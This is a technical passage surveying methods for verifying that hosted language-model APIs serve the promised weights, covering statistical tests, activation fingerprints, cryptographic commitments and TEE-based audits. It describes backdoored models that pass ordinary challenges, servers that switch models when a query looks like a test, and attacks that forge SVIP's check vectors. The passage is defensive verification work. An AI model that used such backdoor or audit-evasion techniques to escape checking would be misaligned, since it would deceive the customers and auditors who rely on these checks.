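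The verifier then collects 50 reference replies to each of five border inputs. Each later check needs only three replies per input, or 15 in total. If the model has changed, one of the tied tokens usually becomes much more likely than the others, so the replies to that input are all the same. A single border input gives weak evidence, because with two equally likely tokens, three replies agree by chance 25% of the time. The chance that this happens on all five inputs is only about 1 in 1,000, so B3IT averages the difference between the reference and new replies over all five.

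The queries that keep B3IT's price low are also easy to recognize as tests, since hardly any customer sends a single random token at temperature 0. B3IT therefore fails PublicCheck's first requirement and is better suited to checking a provider that may make mistakes or undisclosed updates than one that watches for tests.

### Comparing two sets of answers

At ordinary temperatures, a language model gives different answers to the same prompt, so the verifier can't check for exact matches. It needs a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

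Gao and colleagues use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $y$ and $y'$ be two reference answers to a prompt, and $z$ and $z'$ two answers from the API. A kernel $k$ measures the similarity of two answers, here by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over pairs. Suppose that pairs of reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, pairs of API answers also at 12, but mixed pairs at only 9. The discrepancy is then $12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. If both sets came from the same model, mixed pairs would agree as often as the others and the result would be close to zero.

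This kernel is crude because it compares one position at a time. Suppose one model answers "AA" or "BB" with equal probability, and another answers "AB" or "BA" with equal probability. At each position, both models give A and B equally often, so their discrepancy is zero even though they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because stricter kernels need many more samples. For instance, a kernel that counts only identical answers is useless if all 20 answers to a prompt are different.

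The verifier also has to know how large a discrepancy chance alone would produce. A permutation test estimates this by pooling the reference and API answers to each prompt, splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputing the discrepancy, many times over. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one. If the verifier raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, an unchanged model will trigger one about 5% of the time. The *model equality testing* package for Python runs this test, and its example uses 100 splits. With so few, the p-value moves in steps of about 0.01, so a verifier who wants a false-alarm rate of 1% or lower should use thousands.

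Collecting ten replies per prompt can add up on an expensive API, and repeated prompts are easy to notice. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the API only once. They take 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and use a local copy of the reference model to generate 100 reference answers to each. They then rank each token in every answer by how likely the reference model was to produce it at that point, so the third most likely token has rank 3. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.

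Next they find where the API's answer falls among the reference scores. If $m$ is the number of reference answers, $s$ the score of the API's answer and $s_j$ the score of reference answer $j$, the position is

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{j : s_j < s\} + U \cdot \#\{j : s_j = s\}\right),$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An answer that scores higher than 37 of 100 reference answers, with no ties, gets $r = 0.37$. If the API runs the reference model, every position between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A different model tends to bunch the values together in some part of the range. To measure the bunching, Zhu and colleagues sort the $n$ values from the smallest, $r_1$, to the largest, $r_n$, and use the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

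$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

The fractions $(i-0.5)/n$ are where the sorted values would lie if they were perfectly evenly spaced, so a large sum means their spacing is uneven. The test requires the reference model's token probabilities, so it works only for models the verifier can run.

Stability Monitor, from Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, needs no reference weights because it compares an endpoint with its own past. It sends a fixed set of prompts, 800 requests in all, and asks for only a few tokens each time. An embedding model turns every reply into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together. These 800 vectors form a fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the system computes for each prompt the energy distance

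$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ come from the first fingerprint and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the second. The structure is the same as in the MMD, with distances in place of similarities. The system adds up the results for all prompts and obtains a p-value by shuffling the replies within each prompt. It normally takes a new fingerprint every few hours and compares it with a baseline. When the evidence of a change passes a threshold, it records a change event and makes the newest fingerprint the baseline.

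The four methods for language models make different demands on the verifier:

| Method | Reference | API requests per test | Challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (Gao and colleagues) | Answers from known weights or earlier answers from the API | 200 to 250 | 20 to 25 prompts, ten replies each |
| Rank-based uniformity test (Zhu and colleagues) | A copy of the model that the verifier runs | 100 | 100 real user prompts, one reply each |
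| Stability Monitor (Leshin and colleagues) | Earlier answers from the API | 800 | A fixed set of prompts, a few tokens per reply |
| B3IT (Chauvin and colleagues) | Earlier answers from the API | 15, after an initial search | Five border inputs, three replies each |

### Detecting a different model

Each of these methods can usually detect a completely different model. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models in pairs, using ten continuations of each of 25 short Wikipedia passages. Their test detected every swap in all simulated trials, except for some within the Llama family. It distinguished Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B in 76% of trials, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 in 75%. Replacing a model with a smaller one from the same family, the most natural way for a provider to save money, is therefore the most likely swap to go undetected. Collecting more replies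 would make such swaps easier to detect.

The same test supports part of the case against shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues ran it as a second check on three resellers. At one of them, the replies sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. Their first tool, LLMmap, had also placed these replies unusually far from the genuine model. Because the two methods measure different things, a flaw in one tool is a less likely explanation.

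In the B3IT study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog explains one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It had announced the change, but a customer who never read the changelog would have kept using the old name and received the new model's answers. Two more changes, both involving DeepSeek-V3 on other hosts, may reflect a similar replacement. The causes of the remaining five are unknown.

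### Detecting fine-tuning

General fine-tuning changes a model's output even on subjects far from the training data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and then tested it on Wikipedia passages. After a single pass through the data (42 training steps), their test detected the change more than half the time. Zhu and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on just 500 examples and could detect the change within the first pass, whether the data was harmless or harmful.

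Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on altered copies of nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured how well it separated altered from unaltered copies, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. B3IT scored 0.87 for models trained for only one step on one example, a change that few customers would notice. Across all the alterations, which included fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, it scored 0.9. Hourly checks would cost \$2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 scored 0.88 but would cost \$67 a year.

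None of this helps against a well-hidden backdoor unless the challenge contains its trigger. *Trust from afar*, a paper on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A model with a backdoor passed every ordinary set of challenges, but a single query built with knowledge of the trigger exposed the backdoor. A verifier rarely has such knowledge, though it may have some if it suspects a particular attack, such as one that reacts to a company's name.

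### Detecting quantisation

The evidence on quantisation appears to conflict. Gao and colleagues found their test effective at detecting 4-bit and 8-bit copies. With ten replies per prompt, it detected a median of 77.4% of changes across 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit copies and watermarked versions (whose word choices carry a hidden statistical mark). Only the 16-bit copies of 32-bit models often went undetected. But when Zhu and colleagues tried a version of this test on three other models, both it and their own test mostly missed the 8-bit copies.

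To account for providers that use a quantised copy for only some replies, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies from that copy from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rate over the whole range. An ideal test would score 1, and a test that can't detect the copy would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. For 4-bit copies, the rank-based test scored 0.64 for Llama, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. For 8-bit copies, it scored 0.13 for Llama and 0.05 for both Mistral and Gemma, no better than a test that can't detect the copy.

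Differences in design probably explain most of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues used 250 replies at a temperature of 1 and compared them token by token. Zhu and colleagues ran the same test with 100 replies at a temperature of 0.5 and compared characters instead of tokens, which Gao and colleagues had found to weaken the test. Stability Monitor, with 800 requests, detected an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B at the next fingerprint. That was only one model, but the result is consistent with 8-bit copies needing several hundred replies to detect. The published B3IT benchmark doesn't include quantisation.

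Even with ample replies, a test result can be ambiguous. Together AI had disclosed some use of quantisation before Gao and colleagues audited it, but its endpoints passed every test. Either those endpoints ran at full precision or the test missed the difference.

### How much the choice of challenge matters

*Trust from afar* concludes that detection depends mainly on the choice of challenges and less on how the model was altered. The experiments covered fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored copies of GPT-2, as well as a server that switched models when a query looked like a test. This server passed challenges made of repeated tokens, presumably because they were easy to recognise, but a single challenge that mixed several kinds of input exposed it.

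Results for larger models partly agree. For the 4-bit copy of Gemma, the rank-based test's score fell from 0.39 on everyday conversations to 0.30 on mathematics and 0.14 on programming. For the 8-bit copy of Llama, it rose from 0.13 on conversations to 0.25 on mathematics. In the Llama audit, programming and instruction-following prompts exposed endpoints that had passed on Wikipedia passages. The kind of alteration also matters. On the same everyday conversations, Zhu and colleagues' test scored about 0.9 against hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, but 0.05 against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. The GPT-2 result is a good reason to use several kinds of challenges, though some changes may go undetected whichever challenges are used.

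Customers should therefore choose inputs based mainly on what they use the model for. A law firm should include long documents and legal questions, because these resemble its ordinary traffic and it would care most about changes that affect them. It can add some border inputs to make the test more sensitive, sending them in separate requests so that a provider that recognises them doesn't learn to recognise the rest.

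### False alarms from honest servers

An honest server can give different answers with the same weights, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Common inference software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Leshin and colleagues cite work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab that traces much of the variation between runs to this effect. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide which one the server picks, and everything after it may then differ.

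VerIDeep could claim no false alarms because it assumed that a model always returns the same output for the same input. That assumption fails for hosted language models. B3IT relies on the variation, since most of its border inputs would otherwise return the same token every time. If a provider installs software whose results don't depend on batch size, those inputs may stop alternating between tokens and cause an alarm, even though the weights are unchanged and the service has arguably improved.

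Hardware has a measurable effect too. Zhu and colleagues ran three models on A100 and A6000 graphics processors and tested each model's answers on one processor against its answers on the other. At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the rank-based test rejected the same model 6% to 9% of the time and the MMD test 8% to 14%. They count only rates above 50% as significant deviations, so neither test flagged the change of processor. But a customer who runs the MMD test once and acts on the result could face almost three times the planned false-alarm rate.

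A trivial formatting difference can affect a test's result more than a difference in hardware. The MMD test rejected one host of Mistral in every trial. Zhu and colleagues found that the host left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test, which doesn't compare characters by position, had rejected the host in 19% of trials before this correction.

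When a test compares an endpoint with its own past, a hardware change counts as a real change in behaviour, even if it breaks no promise. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm about the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The previous month's results for the model Kimi-K2 are harder to interpret. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, was completely stable, while almost every fingerprint from the host DeepInfra triggered a change event. DeepInfra may have spread requests over servers with different hardware or settings, or it may have served different versions of the model. The fingerprints alone can't distinguish these explanations. Moonshot's results show that its answers stayed the same during the period, but they don't identify the weights that produced them.

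### Setting the alarm rate

Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate raises 3 to 4 false alarms a year on average, with a 97% chance of at least one. A customer who accuses its provider after every alarm will soon lose credibility.

One remedy is to repeat the test after a first alarm and act only if it fails again. If the two tests are independent and each has a 1% false alarm rate, false alarms drop to 0.01% of days, or about one in 27 years. Requiring two failures also lowers sensitivity, so a test that detects a particular change 77% of the time will do so twice in a row only about 60% of the time. Repetition removes only the false alarms caused by random sampling. If new hardware has shifted the answers, the second test will fail as well.

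Stability Monitor instead accumulates evidence over time as e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. The verifier can multiply suitable e-values from successive tests, and without a change the product has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the monitoring lasts. Large changes push the product over the threshold sooner than small ones. In trials with hourly fingerprints, it took one fingerprint to detect a different model family, a newer version, different inference software or quantisation, and 18 to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Leshin and colleagues report one change event for each alteration and no false ones, but each trial was short compared with a year of monitoring.

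To avoid flagging harmless differences, the verifier has to accept more than one version of the model. Gao and colleagues treated both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Llama as acceptable and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from both. This rule keeps the false-alarm rate at its set level whichever version the host uses, but it makes the test less sensitive. A verifier can extend the rule by collecting reference answers on several types of hardware and with several common inference programs. Each added reference can also make it easier for a dishonest provider to pass, so the list should contain only configurations that the contract allows.

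### Reading an alarm or a pass

The chance that an alarm is correct depends partly on how common cheating is. Suppose that 1 host in 100 serves an altered model, and that the test detects this 77% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Testing 100 hosts would produce, on average, about five false alarms and less than one true alarm, so an alarm has only about a 13% chance of being correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and the same sensitivity, the chance rises to 44%. Substitution seems much more common among anonymous resellers, so even a moderately reliable test gives fairly trustworthy alarms for them.

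A confirmed difference can have many causes. When Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, they used a false-alarm rate of 1%, repeated each test ten times and flagged the 11 endpoints that failed at least half of the repeats. Perplexity failed every test it was given. The answers from its version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from those produced by Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers were. Perplexity may nevertheless have used the same weights as Meta. Its answers to the example prompt were continuations of the right kind but varied less than the reference answers, a pattern that a different sampling setting alone could produce.

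The verifier can narrow down the cause by comparing the replies with those from other versions and settings of the model. If they match a 4-bit copy of the promised model but not the 16-bit original, quantisation is the likely cause. If they match the original at a lower temperature, the weights are probably unchanged. The verifier should also check the changelog and ask about hardware changes before accusing the provider, since Parasail and Together AI were both able to explain what had happened.

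A pass is strong evidence only if the test reliably detects the change the customer is worried about. The verifier can measure this beforehand by making that change to its own copy of the model and running the test on it. If the test catches a 4-bit copy in 95 of 100 trials and an 8-bit copy in 7, a pass is good evidence against the 4-bit copy but almost none against the 8-bit copy. When the verifier can't run the model, published results for similar models are the best substitute, though the differences between Llama and Gemma show that they can be unreliable.

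Zhang and colleagues warn that passing their test does not certify that a provider is serving the model it claims to serve, because the test covers only the samples they evaluated. A provider can also undermine the test by randomly mixing in answers from a substitute model or by recognising the challenges. According to *Trust from afar*, no statistical test alone can rule out a server that switches models during an audit. The paper therefore proposes adding a cryptographic proof that ties each answer to a committed model.

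## Making the server commit to its internal computation

A cooperative provider can give the verifier activations as well as text. Activations are the intermediate numbers a language model computes as it passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list for one token at a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer, and the model computes the logits from the final layer's hidden state.

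Hidden states identify a model far better than a single reply does. In *SVIP*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 90,000 prompts to judge from one reply whether it came from Llama-2-13B or one of six smaller models. The classifier rejected 36.1% of the genuine Llama-2-13B replies and accepted 58.9% of the smaller models' replies. Their method based on hidden states made each kind of error less than 5% of the time.

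A server's full activations take up a lot of space, and a dishonest server could send the verifier invented ones. Several schemes therefore make the server commit to its values before the verifier reveals how it will check them.

### Committing before the challenge

In its full form, the procedure has six steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. A customer sends a request, and the server answers it.
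3. The server commits to its trace, the record of the values it computed, for example by sending the root of a Merkle tree.
4. The verifier chooses at random which parts of the trace to check and sends this choice as the challenge.
5. The server opens those parts. It reveals the values, along with the hashes that tie them to the commitments.
6. The verifier recomputes those parts with the committed weights and compares the results.

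Step 3 has to come before step 4 because a server that knew the selection in advance could compute only the selected parts with the promised weights and make up the rest. After sending the root, the server can't change a value without causing a mismatch. The request can be ordinary, because the later selection makes the evidence challenge-sealed.

Suppose a trace consists of 100 blocks, 10 of them false, and the verifier checks 20 blocks at random without checking any block twice. The first block is genuine with probability 90/100, the second with probability 89/99, and so on. The chance of missing every false block is

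$$\frac{\binom{90}{20}}{\binom{100}{20}} = \frac{90}{100}\cdot\frac{89}{99}\cdots\frac{71}{81} \approx 0.095.$$

If the server falsifies 10 blocks in an answer and the verifier checks 20, the verifier catches the server about 90% of the time. Checking 25 blocks raises this to 95%. If the server falsifies 10 blocks in each of two answers and the verifier checks 20 blocks of each, the chance of missing every falsified block falls to 0.9%.

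Random checks work much better against cost-cutting than against targeted manipulation. An operator who skips a tenth of the work to save money leaves roughly a tenth of the blocks false, but one who wants to change an answer can falsify only the last of 100 blocks. Checking 20 blocks at random misses that one 80% of the time.

### Rerunning the model

A verifier that holds the weights can rerun the model on the same text. This takes much less time than the original inference, because the verifier already has the complete answer and can process its tokens in parallel instead of one by one. The remaining difficulty is comparing two sets of activations that differ slightly because of rounding.

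Ordinary hashes match only when the activations are identical, so *TOPLOC* (2025) uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar fingerprints for similar activations. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. If each hidden state has 4,096 two-byte numbers, the hidden states of 32 tokens at a single layer take 262,144 bytes, about a thousand times as much. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. Errors are still possible, since a method that makes none in 1,000 trials, for example, could have a true error rate of about 0.3%.

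*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a reasoning model on answers generated by computers outside its control. Validators checked the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than those computers generated the answers. To save more time, the validators can check a random sample of batches. The project pays for valid batches and penalises invalid ones. If cheating saves a computer's owner 1 cent per batch and the validators check a tenth of the batches, cheating loses money on average once each detected batch costs the owner more than 10 cents.

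*DiFR* (2025) treats the comparison as a statistical test. The verifier needs a full specification of the inference, including the weights, the precision, the sampling settings and the seed from which the server's random number generator derives all its draws. The verifier reruns the model under this specification and tests whether harmless numerical noise alone could explain the differences. The alternative is that the server departed from the specification, for example by using other weights, a lower precision or a different temperature.

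The test is much more discriminating if the verifier knows the random seed. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, and the server picks A whenever the random number is below 0.6. If the number is 0.599, a tiny rounding difference can change the choice to B. If it is 0.3, only a large change in the probabilities can change the choice, so an output of B is strong evidence that the server did not run the model as claimed. Without the seed, the verifier would know only that B was a plausible token. The provider therefore has to agree to a fixed seed and disclose it.

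### Hidden states and a secret

Many customers can't run the reference model even when its weights are public. Sun and colleagues designed SVIP for marketplaces where small companies and individuals rent out computing power. Two of the five authors work at Hyperbolic, one of these marketplaces. The marketplace's operator (the platform) prepares the check once, and customers then run it themselves.

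The platform trains two small networks on the hidden states of the reference model. The server applies the first network to its hidden states for the prompt and returns the resulting vector of 1,024 numbers, about 4 KB, with the answer. The customer applies the second network to this vector to predict a label, then compares it with a label computed directly from the prompt. Because the platform trained both networks only on the reference model, the labels should match if the server runs that model and differ if it runs another.

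The server can easily defeat this version by computing the label itself, then searching for any vector that produces it. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time without running a language model. SVIP therefore makes the label depend on a 48-bit secret that the platform gives only to the customer. The server receives an encoded form of the secret, which it needs to compute an honest vector but shouldn't be able to use to work out the label.

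Sun and colleagues tested five reference models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. A single check wrongly rejected the genuine model 3.0% to 4.4% of the time and accepted a smaller model at most 2.4% of the time. Each check took less than 0.01 seconds for either side. If both error rates are below 5%, combining 30 independent checks reduces each rate to less than 1 in 100,000.

A server that collects several hundred prompts under one secret can train an adapter that makes a small model's hidden states resemble those of the reference model. It can also pose as many customers to collect secrets with their encoded forms, and learn to reverse the encoding. Sun and colleagues therefore propose replacing each secret after 400 to 600 prompts and retraining the networks after 200,000 secrets. Retraining takes less than an hour and a half on one graphics processor (GPU).

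These limits are meant to keep the attacks' success rate below half, which is a lenient standard. With 200,000 examples, the server could already recover between 12% and 40% of new secrets, depending on the model. With 50,000 it could recover at most 2.7%, so a cautious platform should retrain well before the proposed limit.

SVIP also does not verify that the reference model generated the answer, because the vector depends on the prompt and the secret but not on the answer. A server could run the reference model over the prompt to get a valid vector, then generate the answer with a model that needs less compute. It would have to keep the reference model available, but for a long answer it would avoid most of the computation. The main experiments used only smaller models as substitutes, so they provide little evidence about detecting quantised or fine-tuned copies.

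### Committed logits and random audits

The verifier can't hold the weights of a closed model, so *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has the server do the comparison and prove the result. The provider first publishes a hash of the full-precision model. For every request, the server runs its usual, faster version of the model and records the logits each time it chooses a token. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token, it also records how it routes tokens. It then returns the answer with a commitment to these records.

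An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and reveals its role only after receiving the answer and the commitment. The server must then prove how far the committed logits were from those of the full-precision model. It must also prove that the answer and the number of tokens billed follow from the recorded choices. This covers hidden reasoning tokens, whose number can't be checked by testing the visible text. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that overstating this number is a form of model substitution, but they didn't test it separately.

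The comparison makes the full-precision model repeat every choice the server made, because a rounding difference could otherwise make the two texts diverge. At each choice, the proof measures the total variation distance between the two runs' probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. If one run gives two tokens 70% and 30% and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1.

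For Llama3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of choices when the server ran the model in the agreed 16-bit format. The share rose to 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% when the server substituted Llama3-8B. A 1,000-token answer would contain on average 0.17, 17 and 110 of these large deviations, respectively. The auditor flags an answer if its share of large deviations exceeds a preset threshold.

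Guo and colleagues set this threshold high to avoid false alarms. It caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from 8-bit copies, and between 42% and 99% of answers from smaller models. They estimated that it would flag fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest answers. They extrapolated this rate from the distribution of honest answers, because they tested only a few thousand and flagged none of them.

Even a low detection rate is enough to catch a cheating server if the auditor checks many answers. Guo and colleagues consider 3,000 audits a day, with an alarm if at least four answers fail. An honest server would trigger an alarm on fewer than 1 day in 10 million. A server that cheats on 10% of requests, with a 1% chance of detection each time, would trigger one on at least 30% of days. Its chance of going a month without an alarm would be less than 1 in 40,000.

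These results assume that the server cheats on at least 10% of requests. If it cheats on only 1%, the same rule would raise an alarm on about 0.03% of days, and the server would have a 99% chance of avoiding an alarm all month. Adding up the failures over the whole month would work better than judging each day separately, because the auditor could expect about nine failures from this server and fewer than one from an honest server.

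Recording and committing reduced the server's throughput by 0.3% to 1%. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request, so 3,000 proofs take as long as answering 1.2 to 2.7 million requests. This is a small burden for a service that answers a billion requests a day, but impossible for a host that answers 100,000.

The timings also rely on trusted hardware, although Guo and colleagues present the scheme as working without it. Their prototype ran the reference calculation in Intel's TDX, a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is an area isolated by hardware, and the processor can sign a statement of what was loaded into it. A full cryptographic proof could replace the TEE but would require much more computation.

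A valid proof shows that an answer came from the committed model, but that may not be the model the customer was promised. A developer could commit to a cheaper model from the start. To prevent this, an auditor who evaluates the model needs to obtain the hash of the tested weights and publish it with the results.

### Random paths through the network

Full proofs are slow because they cover every step of the calculation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a few individual neurons instead. In their description, neuron $j$ has the activation

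$$a_j = \phi\left(\sum_{i \in G_j} w_{ij}\, a_i\right),$$

where $G_j$ is the set of neurons that feed into it, $w_{ij}$ are the weights on those connections and $\phi$ is a simple function. Suppose two neurons with activations 2 and 3 feed into $j$, their weights are 0.5 and 1, and $\phi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The activation must then be $0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 = 4$, and a trace that gives 5 fails the check.

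The verifier designed by Anchuri and colleagues checks neurons along a random path from the output back to the input. It starts at a random output neuron, checks that neuron's equation, moves to a random neuron among those that feed into it, and repeats this until it reaches the input, which it already knows. Choosing neurons at random from the whole network works poorly because, as they found, two models' activations differ mainly in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would often pass even if the answer was wrong. The server has already committed to the trace, and it opens the weights the verifier needs from a published commitment, so the verifier doesn't need a copy of the model.

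The scheme works only if different models produce clearly different traces. To test this, Anchuri and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by about 5%. On 25 texts, the average gap between claimed and recomputed activations grew from 0.013 in the first of 32 groups of layers to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge a trace by adjusting activations step by step until the activations produced a chosen output. Across about 3.5 million paths through these forgeries, the average gap never fell below 0.37.

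For Llama-2-7B, the method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace and 12.44 milliseconds to check a proof. On the same machine, the full proof system zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. However, zkLLM checks the entire calculation, while a random path provides only statistical evidence. The path proof is also larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 KB for zkLLM.

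A single path gives weak protection against an attacker who changes very little. If a layer has 4,096 neurons and the server falsifies one of them, a random path passes through it with probability 1/4,096. The verifier would need about 2,840 paths for an even chance of finding the false neuron. At 3.4 MB each, the proofs would total almost 10 GB, though some of their data would overlap. Anchuri and colleagues claim protection mainly against servers that run a substantially different model, and protecting language models against arbitrary forgeries remains an open problem. They also leave quantised models for future work, because an attacker could hide changes among the larger rounding errors.

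Closed models pose a further problem because each proof reveals some of the model's weights. These weights and the hashes that authenticate them make up about half of the proof. Llama-2-7B occupies 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, so a customer would need at least about 8,000 proofs to copy it, and a popular service could give out that many in a day. Anchuri and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof to hide the opened values. This would still cover far less computation than a proof of the whole network, but they haven't built it.

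### Recording fine-tuning as well as inference

A customer who pays for fine-tuning of a closed model has to verify the training as well as the final answers, because the provider could skip training steps, leave out data or start from a weaker model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AFTUNE, which records both fine-tuning and inference so that the customer can check parts of them later.

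AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. Everything inside a block can be recomputed from the values at its edges, so the server stores only those values, including activations, weights and gradients. The server sends hashes of them to the customer. Later, the customer selects some blocks, and a TEE at the provider reruns them. The TEE checks that the stored values match the hashes and that the recomputed results match the stored ones within a small tolerance. The weights never leave the provider, and the TEE needs only enough memory for one block at a time.

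The provider computes the hashes itself, and the customer's reason to trust them is that the blocks are connected. Each block's output is the next block's input, and the chain begins with data the customer supplied and a hash of the base model that the provider published before the contract. If the provider puts a false value anywhere in the chain, at least one block won't match.

The customer finds that mismatch only by checking the right block. For a fine-tuning run of 2,048 examples with Llama-3.1-8B, Jin and colleagues calculated the following detection rates, using blocks of four layers and eight steps:

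| Cheating by the provider | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips 50% of the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Skips 25% of the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Replaces all layers at one step | 20% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the training data | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the training data | 10% of the input blocks | 97.8% |
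| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

The last case is like the trace with a single false block, where the chance of detection equals the share of blocks checked. For poisoned data, the customer is much more likely to detect the attack by checking only the blocks where data enters the model. The provider must not be able to predict this choice, so Jin and colleagues recommend starting the checks only after training has finished and all the hashes have arrived. If checks begin earlier, the provider can see how often the TEE runs and may learn which blocks the customer prefers to check.

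AFTUNE can also expose a backdoor without its trigger, provided the customer checks a block that the backdoor affects. Tests of the model's answers usually can't do this. Jin and colleagues applied two published backdoor attacks to four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and both produced deviations far larger than rounding errors in the affected blocks.

Fine-tuning took 18% to 36% longer for Llama-3.1-8B, and 11% to 28% longer for the larger Qwen3-14B. Smaller blocks add more overhead but make concentrated changes easier to detect. During inference, recording increased both models' response times by 4% to 15% and stored about 1 to 4 MB per request. Checking one block of an inference took between 6 and 27 seconds.

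Numerical precision is a bigger obstacle for inference. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, honest recomputation produced errors as large as those from some deliberate changes that altered the model's output, so no tolerance could reliably separate the two. Switching to 32-bit numbers reduced the errors by three to four orders of magnitude, and Jin and colleagues treat 32-bit precision as the minimum for checking inference. But it doubles the memory needed for the weights, so the total overhead for a host that normally serves a 16-bit model would be considerably higher than the measured recording overhead suggests. IMMACULATE avoids this problem by accepting ordinary 16-bit inference and examining the distribution of deviations over many tokens.

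### What the provider and verifier need

None of these checks works on an ordinary API without the provider's help. Customers therefore have to secure them in the contract, and those who buy through a reseller also need the company that runs the model to take part. The schemes differ most in what they ask the verifier to hold:

| Scheme | What the provider supplies | What the verifier holds | Suitable for closed weights? |
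|---|---|---|---|
| *TOPLOC* | Fingerprints of activations | The weights and a machine to run them | Only with a verifier the developer trusts |
| *DiFR* | The answer and full settings, including the seed | The weights and a machine to run them | Only with a verifier the developer trusts |
| SVIP (Sun and colleagues) | A 4 KB vector per prompt | A secret and small networks that a platform trained | No, because the platform needs the weights |
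| IMMACULATE (Guo and colleagues) | Committed logits and a proof on request | A hash of the model | Yes |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | A committed trace and about 3.4 MB per path | A commitment to the weights | Not yet, because proofs reveal weights |
| AFTUNE (Jin and colleagues) | Hashes, stored block edges and a TEE | The hashes | Yes |

The three schemes that require public weights or a trusted verifier suit open models on rented servers, because anyone can download the reference model and the customer mainly wants to know whether the host is running it. A developer that keeps its weights secret could give them to an auditor under contract, but customers would then have to trust the auditor's report. IMMACULATE and AFTUNE avoid sharing the weights, but in their current form they require customers to trust the maker of the TEE instead of an auditor.

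Storage also limits how far back a verifier can look. Guo and colleagues estimate that IMMACULATE needs about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open models, so a service that generates a trillion tokens a day would accumulate about a petabyte of records daily. In one typical configuration, AFTUNE stored 146 GB of data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples. At the same rate, a run with 100,000 examples would need about 7 TB.

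Providers will want to delete these records quickly, and Guo and colleagues allow this after an agreed period if nobody requests an audit. The contract should base that period on how long customers need to notice a problem. If the server deletes its logits after an hour, a customer who becomes suspicious the next day still has the commitment, but the server can no longer open it.

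## How a dishonest server can pass a challenge

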